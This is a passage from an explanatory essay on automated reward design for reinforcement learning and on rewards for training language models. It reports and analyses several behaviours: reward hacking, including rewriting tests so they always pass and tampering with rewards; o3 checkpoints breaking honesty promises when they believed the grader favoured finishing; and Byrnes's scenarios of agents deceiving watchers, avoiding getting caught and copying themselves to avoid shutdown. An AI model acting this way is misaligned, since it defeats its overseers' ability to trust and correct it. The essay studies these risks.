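Q reflects how well the reward and its descendants have scored. N counts how often the search has visited the reward, and N_parent is the same count for the reward it came from. The weight λ falls during the search, and v is based on the language model's own estimate of how promising the reward is.

Suppose reward A has a normalised Q of 0.8 after ten visits, reward B has 0.3 after one, and their parent has been visited 11 times. Leaving out v, the totals at λ = 0.5 are about 1.15 for A and 1.41 for B, so the search explores B. At λ = 0.1 they are 0.87 and 0.52, so it returns to A. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier language-model methods on 17 tasks from the two collections Eureka used. RF-Agent still needs a human-supplied metric to calculate Q.

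Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the metric from the search. They developed their method, RDA, in response to failures such as a humanoid that had to push a package to a target but learned to throw it there. Because the package arrived, the success rate used by Eureka did not show that the reward needed changing. RDA uses a vision-language model to divide the instruction into subtasks and review videos of the trained robot. The model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

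On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA had a success rate of 0.90 and scored 0.95 for following the instruction. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as Eureka but followed the instructions more closely. The success rates come from the simulators' own checks, but another vision-language model judged how well the robots followed instructions, and it may share some of the first model's mistakes. Averaging the subtask scores can also favour the wrong policy. A robot that walks to the package, stands behind it and touches it perfectly but never pushes it would score 0.75, while one that scores 0.7 on all four subtasks would average only 0.7.

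*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) combines a tree of past experiments with a video judge. One language model proposes a change, a second criticises it, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. On seven movement tasks, ROOT's average score from a video judge was 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51 to 63 percent of pairwise comparisons, the low end of which is barely above chance.

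Their results also include simulator measurements, which sometimes differ sharply from the video judge's assessments. The table shows two gaits of a four-legged robot. Language2Reward, an older method, uses a language model to fill in templates that others have designed.

| Method and gait | Video judge, out of 5 | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROOT, trot | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka, trot | 4.67 | 79.6% |
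| Language2Reward, trot | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| ROOT, pace | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Language2Reward, pace | 4.39 | 13.7% |

The measured accuracy multiplies scores for staying upright, matching a commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give only about 7 percent, so a robot with a good trot at the wrong speed could score very low. The judge may have been right about the gait, but a reward chosen on its verdict alone could still produce a robot that moves at the wrong speed.

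All these searches need many training steps because they train a policy for almost every reward they try. RDA used five rounds of four rewards on the tabletop tasks, with 50 million steps for each reward, or a billion steps per search. On the humanoid tasks, it used 40 rewards and 400 million steps. ROOT used 20 to 30 million steps per reward in one simulator and about 98 million in another, and it always trained from scratch. At the pace assumed in the brick-stacking experiment, 16 real robots would need about six weeks for a billion steps, so such searches are practical only in simulation.

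### How OMNI-EPIC invents a task

Eureka and its successors need someone to name the task. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe a system that also invents the task and writes code for the simulated world. It therefore isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary like XLand's or to a set of terrains like POET's. The system keeps an archive of the tasks its agents have learned and those they have failed. The fourth task in one run shows how it works:

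1. The archive already contained a bridge with gaps and a bridge whose segments moved up and down. Agents had learned to cross both.
2. The system picked a task from the archive at random and retrieved up to five similar successes and five similar failures. From these, the language model Claude 3 Opus proposed a bridge with gaps and moving segments.
3. Claude 3 Opus wrote the world as a program, with two platforms 25 metres apart and six segments between them. If a program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and can try to fix it up to five times.
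4. The same program contained a reward and a separate success check. The robot earned 1 at each step if it stayed high enough and lost 1 otherwise, and it also earned a reward for approaching the far platform.
5. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the new task with similar ones in the archive and judged it interesting enough to train on.
6. A new agent started from the policy that had crossed the moving bridge. Agents trained for 2 million steps per task, which took about an hour on two graphics processors.
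7. The agent passed the success check, so the task went into the archive as a success. After a failure, the system can revise the task or its reward and try once more. If that fails too, it stores the task as a failure.

Failures also influence later proposals. In the same run, an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing. After another agent failed on an obstacle course, the system proposed one with fewer obstacles.

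### What the experiments measured

Faldor and colleagues first ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 rounds without training any agents, and assumed that every task would succeed. Starting from three task descriptions, it produced tasks such as football games, restaurant work, dodgeball and a search-and-rescue mission. But the robot could only drive, turn and jump. The researchers had stated in the prompt that it couldn't pick things up, yet one task was to pick up debris on a construction site. The generated code counted a piece of debris as picked up as soon as the robot touched it. The run therefore shows that OMNI-EPIC can propose varied tasks, but it gives no evidence that a robot could learn them.

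The researchers did train agents in five shorter runs. In the main one, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. Starting from an earlier policy helped agents learn a median of 63.2 percent of tasks across repeated runs of 25 tasks, compared with 36.8 percent from scratch. In single ablation runs, agents learned seven tasks when the system had no access to past failures and none when the prompt left out the instruction to propose tasks of suitable difficulty.

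To measure variety, the researchers used a program to count how many regions the tasks occupied on a map of task descriptions and code. The full system's tasks covered significantly more of the map than those from versions without the archive or without any request for interesting tasks. To measure progress, the researchers counted the tasks that agents had learned and that a language model considered interesting. Every task the full system's agents learned counted as interesting, which isn't surprising because a language model had already filtered the tasks for interest.

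In the human evaluation, fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed the described task, but not whether the task was novel or difficult. They agreed with the success check 72.7 percent of the time. In the main run, the check passed 16 of 22 attempted tasks, so someone who always answered "success" would also have matched it on 72.7 percent of those tasks. The study may have used a different mix of videos, but the figure is too low to make the check a reliable substitute for a person.

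### Generated checks that don't match their tasks

Some of the disagreement probably came from the checks themselves. Faldor and colleagues published the code for many tasks, and several success checks would accept the wrong behaviour:

| Task as described | What the code checks | What would pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a cube into a target zone | Distance from the robot to the zone | Driving into the zone without the cube |
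| Push a box to a wall, climb on it and jump onto the wall | Any contact between the robot and the wall | Bumping into the wall |
| Start a chain reaction of dominoes | Whether any domino is moving downwards | Knocking over one domino |

The check for the moving bridge is instead too strict. The task is complete when the robot reaches the far platform, which is 3 metres wide, but the code requires the robot to be within 25 cm of the platform's centre. The code uses half the platform's thickness where it should probably use half its width. The agent passed anyway, but one that stopped a metre from the centre would have counted as a failure.

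Faldor and colleagues argue that a separate success check is less open to reward hacking because the agent doesn't learn from it. This is an advantage if the reward and the success check have different flaws. In the cube task, though, both the reward for moving the cube and the success check measure the robot's distance from the zone, so the agent can learn to leave the cube behind and still pass. In the wall task, each new contact with the wall adds 10 to the reward, so the robot can collect rewards by repeatedly bumping into the wall and backing away.

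A false success can also affect later tasks. The system might show the language model the cube task as evidence that the robot can push cubes, and train another agent starting from a policy that only learned to drive to the zone. People could catch such errors by reading the code or watching the robot, but they would have to review every new task.

### Has reward engineering ended?

*The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026) argues that objectives written in ordinary language can replace hand-designed numerical rewards in multi-agent systems. The opposing view is that the design work moves into prompts, metrics and success checks. Eureka is good evidence for the first view in the single-agent case, because it produced competitive rewards for very different robots from the same general instructions. RDA and ROOT go further, since they can choose between rewards by observing the robot's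 behavior.

However, none of these experiments had several agents learning together. Even in Eureka's two-handed tasks, one policy controls both hands. With a group of agents, the reward also has to divide credit among them. If two robots carry a table and one does all the lifting, a reward for moving the table gives both robots the same amount. "Carry the table together" is easy to write, but a program still has to turn it into rewards that teach the second robot to help. All the methods here also still train their policies on numerical rewards, even though a language model writes the reward formula.

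Eureka and OMNI-EPIC still depend on material that people write, but much of it is reusable. People wrote a great deal for OMNI-EPIC, including five example worlds, a description of the robot, a ban on mazes and a suggested range for the reward terms. They wrote this material once, and the system used it for every task. Eureka's general advice was also reusable. Each new task still needed its own metric, but a one-line metric is usually much less work to write than a reward like the one for stacking bricks.

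With RDA, most of the remaining work on each task is writing the instruction. The humanoid tasks came without written descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own to capture what people would want. For one task, they told the robot to stand behind the package, keep contact with it and push it to the target. If they had written only "move the package to the target", throwing it would have followed the instruction.

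## Training language models on work that is hard to check

RDA needs a carefully worded instruction for each task and a model that can judge whether the robot followed it. AI companies need the same two things to train language models, which is now the largest use of reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete.

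### Rewards from automatic checks

A short program can check a model's answer to a maths problem against a known answer, or check its code by running a test suite, a set of small trials that working code should pass. Researchers call rewards based on such checks *verifiable rewards*.

One such check can cover an enormous number of tasks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language a computer can check, and generated 100 million more by practising with the checking program. The checker is a goal-conditioned reward whose goals are all the statements that can be written in that language, so a new theorem doesn't need a new reward.

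Test suites are less general, because each coding task needs its own tests. They can also have loopholes. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the researcher Steven Byrnes mentions a coding reward that a model could earn by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one that let models tamper with the reward and one that relied on models to assess their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

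Much of the work people want from language models has no answer key or test suite. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92 percent when the source data give 78 percent. A program that checks whether the file exists will accept the report, and a model that judges its overall impression may accept it too. A better program could catch the error by recalculating the rate, but somebody would have to write it for this particular report. The next task might be sorting support tickets, which would need a different program.

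### Judging finished work

Another approach is to let the agent do the work first and have a judge score the result. The judge can be a person, a model, or a person helped by models. As with SAIL's robot-sitter, nobody has to write a reward function beforehand.

Alignment researchers call the remaining difficulty the *reward engineering problem*, after Dewey's principle. The problem is to set up the judging so that a model scores best by behaving well.

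An agent's work can be hard to judge even if the judge is more capable than the agent, because the judge may not know how the agent produced it. Suppose the agent is asked to compose an original tune but slightly alters an old one. The agent only had to know that one tune, but the judge would have to compare the result with every tune ever written. Showing the judge more of the process, such as the files the agent opened, can help, but it won't reveal the copying if the agent memorised the tune during training.

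Two other approaches use an expert's demonstrations. The agent can imitate the expert, but an agent less skilled than the expert may do worse by copying the expert's fast work than by working slowly and checking each step. The agent can also infer a reward from the expert's actions. That reward then has to score the agent's own attempts, including shortcuts the expert never took, so it has the same weaknesses as a judge.

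### A rubric for every web application

In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one language model as a judge to train another to build small web applications. A user might ask for a quiz, a budget planner or a physics simulation, and the model writes the whole program. Comparing the program with a stored answer would be of little use, because there are many good ways to build a quiz.

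Each request gets its own rubric. People wrote general rules for making rubrics, and a language model applies them in five steps. It expands the request to settle important details that the user left open, extracts the requirements, groups them into features, splits the features into items that can fail separately, and removes duplicates and anything the request doesn't support. The model in training receives the expanded request, so it is less likely to lose marks for requirements it couldn't have inferred from the original.

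Claude Opus 4.8 then judges the application by reading its code. The reward depends on how many of four stages the application passes:

1. If the answer doesn't contain a web page in the required format, the reward is 0.
2. If the code has serious errors, the reward is also 0.
3. If the code is valid but would fail when it ran, the reward is 0.1.
4. If the application passes these three stages, the rubric determines the reward.

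The formula for the last stage is

R = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P)

where P is the sum of the penalties for the faults the judge finds, up to a limit just below 1. Each penalty depends on what kind of item failed and how badly:

| Type of item | Missing | Present but broken | Small defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visual effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

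Suppose a quiz has a results page that doesn't open and lacks the rule that wrong answers lose a point. The broken main feature and the missing rule each carry a penalty of 0.25. P is therefore 0.5, and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Because the formula adds up penalties without dividing by the number of items, a given fault lowers the score by the same amount whether the rubric has five items or fifty. This keeps a long rubric from diluting serious faults. But if two items overlap, the formula can penalize one fault twice. Knox and colleagues looked for this error, among others, in reward functions for driving.

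Three missing main features already add up to 1.05, which is over the limit on P, so further faults do not lower the reward. A nearly empty page that loads properly earns slightly more than 0.2, while an ambitious application that crashes earns 0.1. This ordering probably helps a model that still writes a lot of broken code, but it also rewards the model for attempting less.

### Turning the scores into training

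Jin and colleagues use a training algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each request eight times and compares the results. The *advantage* of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

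Partial credit lets the model learn even when every attempt falls short. If the reward is 1 for an application that meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the model succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts, the probability that all eight attempts at a request fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. The model then learns nothing from roughly two requests in three. With the staged reward, eight imperfect applications will usually have different scores, so the model can still learn from them.

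Now suppose two of the eight applications crash and score 0.1, four have the quiz's two serious faults and score 0.6, and two are perfect and score 1. The average is 0.575, and the advantages are about −1.5, 0.1 and 1.3. The four applications with the quiz's faults score slightly above average, so training makes both them and their faults more likely.

To make the lesson more precise, the judge also quotes the code that seems responsible for each fault. A program finds those lines and related ones, such as other functions that use the same variable. It then multiplies the strength of the training signal for each token by a weight:

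| Part of the code | Below-average answer | Answer at or above the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly connected to a fault | 3 | 1 |
| Related to that code | 1.5 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1.2 |

Training discourages the faulty lines in a bad answer more than the rest of the code, and reinforces the faulty lines in a good answer slightly less than the rest.

### What the model learned, and at what cost

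Jin and colleagues, mostly from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters. Before this training, the model passed 9.05 percent of tasks on a test called MiniAppBench. Training on example answers raised this to 26.85 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 41.25 percent, about the same as the 41.14 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025.

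They also trained versions with parts of the feedback removed or changed:

| Training | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| Example answers only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 for meeting every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Staged reward | 33.00% |
| Staged reward, always penalising faulty code | 37.00% |
| Staged reward with the weights in the table above | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward was almost useless here, much as the sparse reward was for the brick-stacking arm. The largest gain came from identifying the faulty code, which is impossible with a single number. But in the practical tools category, the pass rate fell from 31.58 to 24.14 percent during reinforcement learning.

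Three of the researchers had also helped create MiniAppBench, so its standards for a good application may have influenced the rewards they designed. On ArtifactsBench, a second test from a different group with another scoring method, the score rose from 71.71 to 76.19. This gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model had learned more than its judge's preferences. The judge never runs an application, so it can miss a button that looks correct in the code but fails in a browser.

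Jin and colleagues wrote 55,000 requests for the first phase of the experiment and chose 3,626 of them for reinforcement learning, favouring those where the model's attempts varied in quality. They used 64 H200 graphics processors. Each training update used 512 applications, and the settings allowed up to 2,000 updates, or about a million applications. If human judges spent five minutes on each application, they would need more than 85,000 hours to assess them all.

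People still wrote the rules for rubrics, the table of penalties and the judge's instructions, but only once for this kind of work. A language model wrote the rubric for each request before reinforcement learning began. Most of the rules concern user interfaces and program code, so designers would have to rewrite many of them for legal advice or weekly reports.

### Testing a reward before using it

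Feng and colleagues, who work at Huawei, try to cover a wider range of office work. Their system, also called Reward Engine, builds a new set of checks for each task:

1. Three language-model reviewers draft the requirements before they see any attempt. They then revise their drafts after examining a few initial attempts.
2. The system turns each requirement into a check that gives a verdict with its evidence. For the weekly report, the evidence might be that the check expected 78 percent and found 92 percent.
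3. It creates examples to test the checks, including correct work, work with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label these examples without seeing the checks.
4. If a check disagrees with a label, the system tries to repair the check. It accepts a repair only if it corrects at least one mistake, keeps every earlier correct verdict, and leaves no example without a verdict.
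5. It then freezes the checks while the agent works.

This addresses one of the main weaknesses of hand-written rewards, which is that people often use them before testing them on behaviour that should fail. A test case in which the humanoid threw the package to its target might have exposed the flaw in its reward before training. But the labels come from language models too, and Feng and colleagues didn't measure how accurate they are. If a label is wrong, the system keeps it just as it would keep a correct one. It also can't test a requirement that none of the reviewers thought of.

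So far, the checks only help an agent revise its work and choose between versions. The system doesn't use them to train the underlying language model. For each task, the agent produces one version from the task alone, one with the checks and a critic's feedback, and one with a different kind of guidance. The system keeps the first version unless another ranks higher and passes every check the first passed.

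Feng and colleagues tested this on 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, a collection of tasks for agents that use software tools:

| Result | WorkBuddy Bench | Claw-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score without the checks | 81.05 | 89.44 |
| Average score of the selected version | 82.21 | 91.47 |
| Passed in all three runs, without the checks | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Passed in all three runs, selected version | 54.0% | 83.7% |
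| Passed in all three runs, always using the revision | 56.0% | 87.5% |

The agent became more consistent, but its average score on the office tasks improved so little that the difference could be due to chance. The system also makes many more calls to language models than an ordinary attempt does. Feng and colleagues don't compare it with an agent that uses the same amount of computing for extra attempts, so some of the gain may come from the additional computing.

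They also compared the checks with the benchmarks' own graders. When a grader scored one version above another, the checks gave the same order or a tie in 82.3 percent of the pairs on WorkBuddy Bench and 80.5 percent on Claw-Eval. Counting ties makes the measure somewhat generous, and the system may also have seen some of these versions while building the checks.

That level of agreement may be enough for choosing among three versions, but it is less reassuring for training. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so at the same error rate about five pairs would be in the wrong order. Training also optimizes for high scores much more strongly than a few revisions do, and freezing a flawed check gives the model a fixed target to exploit. Feng and colleagues mention this risk and leave reinforcement learning for future work.

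### Models that learn about their graders

A model trained on many judged tasks may learn to reason about the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls whatever scores a model's output the *grader*, and calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model does the job properly when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. It behaves differently from a model that cares about the job only when it believes that the grader rewards something else. Ordinary training can't separate the two models because they get the same rewards.

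To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents meant to give them opposite beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

Telling a model what the grader wants would have been easier, but models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

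The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, from a run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
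| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes, and it often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. The difference between the two copies is a more useful measure than the absolute rates, which are harder to interpret because both sets of documents discussed honesty and seem to have made the models more honest overall.

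Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular.

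They found a larger effect in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

The result may not apply to all language models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, but didn't find the effect. This suggests that verifiable rewards alone aren't always enough to produce reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the original finding, because it was one person's project during a course and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in more than one way. The o3 checkpoints also lacked safety training, so results from them don't show how the released model would behave.

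### Predictions about more varied training

The idea that a wider range of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely is a theoretical prediction. The o3 experiment can't show whether it is true, because it compared earlier and later stages of a single run, not narrow training with varied training.

*Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

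Suppose developers run a million training attempts. If they use one environment, a trick that works only there could earn rewards in all million attempts. If they divide the attempts equally among 1,000 environments, each such trick can earn rewards in at most 1,000 attempts. Working out what the grader scores highly could still earn rewards in all million, so training would reinforce it much more than any one trick.

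But doing what the user asked is also useful in every environment. If every grader scored work as users would, a helpful model and a reward-seeking one would earn the same rewards. The reward-seeking model has an advantage only where a grader is wrong. If 2 percent of the 1,000 environments have flawed graders, there are 20,000 attempts in which a model could earn more reward by guessing how the grader scores than by doing the job. Better graders should therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, though they wouldn't remove a habit the model had already learned.

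When a model learns the wrong lesson, the usual remedy is to add more varied tasks until that lesson no longer earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will continue to score well.

### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want to rely less on judges. They object that a judge usually scores an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, an expert may approve a health assistant's advice without seeing whether the patient gets better. Relying on judges also limits how good the agent can become, because it can't learn a better strategy if the judge doesn't recognise it as better.

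"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens in the world. A health assistant could use the patient's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can still provide the reward. If a recipe assistant suggests a cake, the person who eats it can report whether it tasted good, which is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

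This answers the claim that the world supplies no reward, at least for agents connected to enough instruments. The world contains many measurable quantities, including costs, error rates, crop yields and exam results. It is harder to choose which of them to reward for a particular user.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals. Their proposal amounts to a reward of the form

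r_t = f_w(x_t, u_t)

where x_t stands for the agent's interactions with its environment, u_t for its interactions with the user, and w for the network's adjustable settings. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.

The agent learns to maximise r_t, while feedback such as the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts w. This setup resembles the optimal reward problem of Sorg and colleagues, with the user's feedback as the objective and the network's output as the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton hope that a little feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

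The proposal also allows for tasks that nobody foresaw when the agent was designed, because the user names the goal later. Silver and Sutton expect that people could correct many bad rewards as problems appeared, much as managers change a target when employees start gaming it. People could give an agent told to make paperclips a new reward when they became concerned, long before it used up the planet's resources. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They sketch the idea in a few paragraphs and don't test it.

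Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build an AI that learns entirely from its own experience. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors, that the company will do this without pre-training, the stage in which language models learn from huge amounts of text.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn this way, but argues that the proposed reward would make them dangerous. His first objection is that an agent could raise the measurement without improving what it is meant to measure. If steps on a wearable tracker count towards fitness, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it found a way to control the user, it could also force them to exercise and prevent them from changing the goal.

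Silver and Sutton would presumably adjust the reward after noticing the first of these problems. Byrnes accepts that this trial and error works today, but he expects it to fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate it. An agent that wants to keep its current goal would have a reason to behave well while people are watching, or to copy itself somewhere they can't switch it off, and correcting the reward after such a plan has succeeded would be too late.

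The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can correct a bad reward. Silver and Sutton treat it as an error that people can find and fix gradually, while Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable agent would interfere. In CoastRunners, the error was obvious because the boat went in circles, and the boat had no way to hide this from the researchers. Nobody has shown how capable an agent must be before researchers can no longer rely on noticing such errors, or that this change must be sudden.

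Byrnes's second objection applies even if the reward's sensors work correctly. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. A penalty for lying, for example, can only apply to lies that somebody detects, so it may teach the agent either to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects powerful agents to learn to avoid getting caught, because successful deception escapes the penalty and may earn a reward. Almost every reward in this field is behaviourist by his definition, including those from rubrics and model judges.

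*Foom & Doom 2*, another of his essays, adds that failures like the CoastRunners circles will become a serious problem again because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. This part of the argument looks weaker now that Jin and colleagues have written their requirements in ordinary language and used a language model as a judge to interpret them during training. An instruction such as "don't cheat" can affect the reward without a programmer defining cheating. But the judge can only penalise the cheating it detects, so the problem with behaviourist rewards remains.

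Byrnes is less worried about current language models because they acquire much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learned only from experience wouldn't inherit human kindness this way. The o3 results complicate the comparison a little, because o3 also learned from human writing and still broke its promises when it predicted that the grader would approve.

He calls for a separate field of research, reward function design, to find out what kind of reward would make a powerful agent care about people. His main clue is that most people care about others, even when nobody is watching. He thinks the brain's reward system responds partly to thoughts, so a person can feel bad about hurting a friend who will never find out. A similar reward for an AI would have to depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. Curiosity bonuses already depend on an agent's internal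 predictions, but detecting concern for other people is much harder.

Byrnes says he has made some progress but has no solution. His approach would also need a reliable way to read an agent's motives. If that reading were wrong, training could reward thoughts that only look like concern, just as the brick-stacking agent was rewarded for turning a brick upside down instead of lifting it.
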